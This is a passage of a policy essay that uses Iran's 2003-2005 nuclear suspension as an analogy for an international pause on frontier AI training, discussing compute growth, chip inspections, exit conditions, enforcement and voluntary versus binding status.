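The activities that a pause allows to continue may matter more in AI than they did in Iran. Iran shut down its centrifuges at Natanz in November 2003 and restarted uranium conversion at Isfahan 21 months later, in August 2005. If governments stopped AI training for the same length of time but left the chip makers alone, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter could still double every nine months, to take a hypothetical rate.

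If the computing power the industry sells each quarter doubled every nine months, it would grow about fivefold over 21 months. If the total stock of chips grew at the same rate, a training run that once took 100 days on a given share of the world's chips would take 20. By comparison, Iran used the loopholes in its first suspension to increase its stock of centrifuge rotors by only about a quarter.

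If research continued, better algorithms would also cut the calculations needed for a given level of ability to about a seventh over the same 21 months, at the rate Scher and colleagues cite. Combined with five times the computing power, this would be equivalent to a roughly 34-fold increase in computing power. A developer whose computers were 30 times too weak to train a dangerous model when the pause began could train it once the pause ended.

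The real increase would probably be smaller. Companies buy many of their chips for training and might order fewer if they could not train. But they also need chips to run existing models for customers. If they expected the pause to end on a known date, they would also have good reason to stock up. Iran did something similar on a small scale when it made several tonnes of UF6 gas in the weeks before the Paris suspension took effect.

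In Gan's model, the last workable date for a pause would fall from month 18.9 to month 10.9 if computing power doubled every three months instead of every six. A linear extrapolation to a doubling every nine months gives about month 27. This is only a rough guide, because Gan's figure is for the computing power that developers have installed, while the nine-month rate in the example is for new sales. Still, an agreement that slowed the growth of computing power could last longer without any improvement in monitoring.

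Scher and colleagues would let factories keep making chips, but would require each chip to be tracked and large groups of chips to be kept in monitored buildings. They considered the objection that this leaves too little warning of a breach. If countries instead dismantled their chips and the supply chain, a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose the milder rule so that people could keep using existing AI. That is a reasonable trade, but it makes the agreement depend on inspectors noticing a breach quickly. The Europeans accepted a similar dependence in Paris when they let Iran keep its centrifuges under seal.

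### Who would check

The IAEA, which neither side controlled, monitored Iran's suspension, and it had been investigating the programme for almost two years before it drew up its baseline inventory. AI has no comparable inspectorate. Under the draft treaty, the United States and China would check on each other, partly through their own intelligence agencies, because neither would trust anyone else to do it.

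A pause in AI development would also require a much larger inventory. Inspectors in Iran had to list the equipment at a few plants and at the workshops Iran had declared. Scher and colleagues want the coalition to find the world's existing AI chips and to allow clusters more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, only in monitored buildings. They reject the easier approach of tracking only new chips because it would leave a large hidden stock. They also reject the easier approach of voluntary declarations, which they think would fail because each government would assume the other was hiding chips. The IAEA's experience supports them on declarations, since its inspectors could never rule out undeclared workshops in Iran.

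In one respect, advanced AI chips should be easier to monitor than centrifuge parts, because only a few companies can make them, whereas a small private workshop can make a rotor. Frontier training also needs thousands of these chips in large data centres that use a great deal of electricity. Inspectors checking chips and data centres during a pause might therefore do better than the IAEA did with Iran's contractors.

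For now the companies are arranging their own checks. Amodei has promised outside evaluators the same access as employees, including offices, badges and laptops, and Altman has said OpenAI will do the same. Elham Tabassi, of the Brookings Institution, told Huamani and Chan that until companies make their commitments firm and public, such auditing remains "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled". Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a handful of powerful companies in one country would set the rules for everyone. The IAEA's checks beyond Iran's safeguards duties were also voluntary, and Iran had 40 of the agency's seals removed in the summer of 2004. But the agency publicly reported the removal to 35 governments. An evaluator working inside a company would need a similar right to report without the company's permission.

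### How it would end

The Paris Agreement tied the suspension to the progress of the talks, which gave the Europeans a reason to negotiate slowly. Finke proposes a five-year term for an AI agreement. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. The conditions would address AI escaping human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If the governments could not agree on them by the end of the five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

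This plan has the opposite problem, because a stalemate would end the agreement unless everyone agreed to extend it. Delay would therefore help whichever country most wanted to resume, since it could reject every condition the new organisation proposed until the five years ran out. The drafters could reduce this risk by extending the limits for a further period if the talks failed, but a country that feared being trapped might then refuse to sign.

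Finke also compares the possible conditions. A fixed date is easy to verify, but its arrival is little evidence that AI has become safe. Progress in safety research is more relevant, but governments would find it harder to agree on when there had been enough. Finke suggests asking a council of experts, but governments may weigh the risks differently and resent being bound by the council's answer.

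Jenkins's proposed test for Iran, a completed IAEA investigation, would have taken years longer than Iran was willing to wait. The conditions in the draft treaty are even more demanding. Scher and colleagues suggest both a record of solving problems in alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) over several years and a consensus that the methods work for superintelligence. Nobody can show that directly without building a superintelligence, so the consensus would have to rest on theory and on tests of weaker systems.

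Governments would find it easier to agree on lifting a pause in stages than on a single test for ending it. Finke envisages raising the limit on training gradually as conditions are met. Iran and the Europeans could have tried this by reopening Isfahan before Natanz, and several Iranian proposals suggested something similar. That would not have settled whether Iran could eventually enrich uranium. Similarly, governments could agree on the first few steps in AI while disagreeing about whether anyone should ever build superintelligence. They would at least learn whether the inspections worked before taking a larger risk.

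### After a breach

Europe's only serious penalty was referral to the UN Security Council, which it had to base on Iran's reporting failures from before the suspension. Referral would be useless against the United States or China, which can both veto the Council's decisions. Finke assumes that a powerful country that broke an AI agreement would mainly risk its reputation. Finke also mentions a more hopeful proposal, which would give each member a digital key that could shut down the others' AI infrastructure. That would require technology that does not yet exist at scale and trust that is hard to imagine between rivals.

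Scher and colleagues propose diplomacy and sanctions, followed if necessary by other means of disrupting a dangerous AI project. These could involve attacks like those on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, which stopped enrichment but also ended inspections at the bombed sites. A threat to attack a nuclear-armed country would also be hard to believe.

In Gan's model, if one country breaks the agreement, the other responds by restarting its own programme. The Europeans had nothing similar to restart. This makes an agreement between rivals more self-enforcing than the Iranian one, because neither has to persuade a board of governors before it can act. But the threat to restart works only if the country making it would prefer a race to waiting. Gan also ran the model with the much higher risks of the scenario it is based on, in which a race that began at once would end in catastrophe 80 per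 cent of the time. At that level of risk, the leader would rather let the other side get ahead than race, so its threat is not credible. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research have made a race less dangerous, and by month 10.4 the pause is no longer sustainable.

The governments most frightened of AI may be the worst placed to enforce a pause by threatening to abandon it, because resuming development would increase the danger they fear. They would need a penalty that did not, such as cutting off the offender's supply of chips. The chip supply chain is concentrated enough to make this possible against many countries, though less so against one that can make its own chips.

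### Voluntary or binding

Iran would almost certainly have refused to accept suspension as a legal obligation. Calling it voluntary helped Rouhani defend it at home and spared the Europeans a legal argument they might have lost. A voluntary AI pause would have similar advantages. Altman has said that OpenAI does not need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before acting on safety. A government could try a short pause without conceding that it has no right to develop the technology, and without waiting for a treaty to be ratified. Finke's review gives this reasoning some support, since countries may be more willing to join an agreement if they can see how to leave it.

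A voluntary pause is easy to leave. Iran resumed part of its suspended work three times, each time about a week after giving notice: production of centrifuge parts in June 2004, uranium conversion in August 2005 and research at Natanz in January 2006. A week was enough time for inspectors to move their cameras but not for governments to agree on a response. Companies can change course even faster, and their competitors gain from every week they pause. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the pauses of 2026 but told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and not just ad hoc decisions.

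A binding treaty would not prevent withdrawal either. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, although many members do not recognise its departure, and the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. But both treaties required months of notice and a statement of the extraordinary events that justified leaving. Finke recommends four months' notice for an AI agreement so that members can keep ahead of an outsider that is catching up. Four months is roughly the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre.

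Voluntary status seems worth accepting for a first pause of a few months, provided that each side promises to give enough notice before leaving for the others to react. Even a promise as voluntary as the suspension itself would have helped in Iran's case, because breaking it would have been a clear breach of faith, whereas the parties could dispute whether talks were "proceeding". Voluntary status is harder to justify for a pause of several years, because the longer the pause lasts, the more computing power accumulates and the more a country could gain by leaving suddenly. At Gan's starting point, a cheat needs a year to catch up, so four months' notice would be ample. Two years later, four months would be most of the time a cheat needs.

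### Where the analogy fails

Iran was the only party that stopped anything. Britain and France kept their nuclear weapons, and the three European governments gave up no enrichment. Much of Iran's resentment came from being asked to do without something that other countries were free to have. In an AI pause, the United States and China would give up the same thing at the same time, which is fairer and should be easier to defend at home. Amodei's own comparison, with Cold War treaties that capped each side's missiles, fits a pause between two leading powers better than the Iranian case does.

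Iran also suspended enrichment under outside threats. Its leaders feared action by the Security Council and, in 2003, the American army across the border. Nobody can threaten the United States or China in the same way. They would pause only if each thought that continuing endangered itself, or that it would be better off if both stopped. The Iranian case therefore offers little guidance on how to get either government to negotiate. It is more useful for understanding what happens after a government has agreed to stop and begins to regret it.

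The comparison with Iran fits companies somewhat better. A single AI company that pauses while its rivals carry on makes the sacrifice alone, as Iran did, and it may pause partly to avoid harsher regulation. But its investors and customers can leave. Iran lost little in the short run by stopping its centrifuges, which had never earned any money, whereas an AI company that delays its next model may lose its place in the market.

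An AI pause would involve more parties than Iran's suspension, which did not depend on what Saudi Arabia or Brazil did with their own nuclear programmes. According to Scher and colleagues, a pause by the United States alone might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and a pause by both countries might last a couple of years before someone else caught up. Each outsider that refused to join would give the members another reason to leave.

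The time gained in an AI pause would also serve a different purpose. Iran and the Europeans were supposed to use the suspension to negotiate and rebuild trust, but had little to show for it when the talks failed. During an AI pause, researchers could work on making AI safer, and their results would still be useful if the agreement collapsed. In Gan's model, this work makes a long pause much more valuable than a short one. It is less clear how quickly real safety research would progress without more capable models to study.

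The greatest difference is that AI research gives inspectors less to see. Inspectors in Iran struggled with centrifuge rotors, but they could at least count them and seal the box. An improved training algorithm may be a few pages of code, and its author can remember the idea. The draft treaty relies on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence to enforce its research ban. The small number of people with the necessary skills, estimated at thousands or tens of thousands, is some help, according to the draft. In Iran, interviews and documents exposed a good deal of hidden work, but often years after it had taken place. With algorithms improving threefold a year, a delay of that length would defeat the purpose of the ban.

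Trained models are hard to account for as well. Iran offered in 2005 to export the gas it made at Isfahan, and inspectors could have weighed each shipment to confirm that it had left the country. A developer that handed over a model could keep a copy, and inspectors would have no similar measurement to rule that out.
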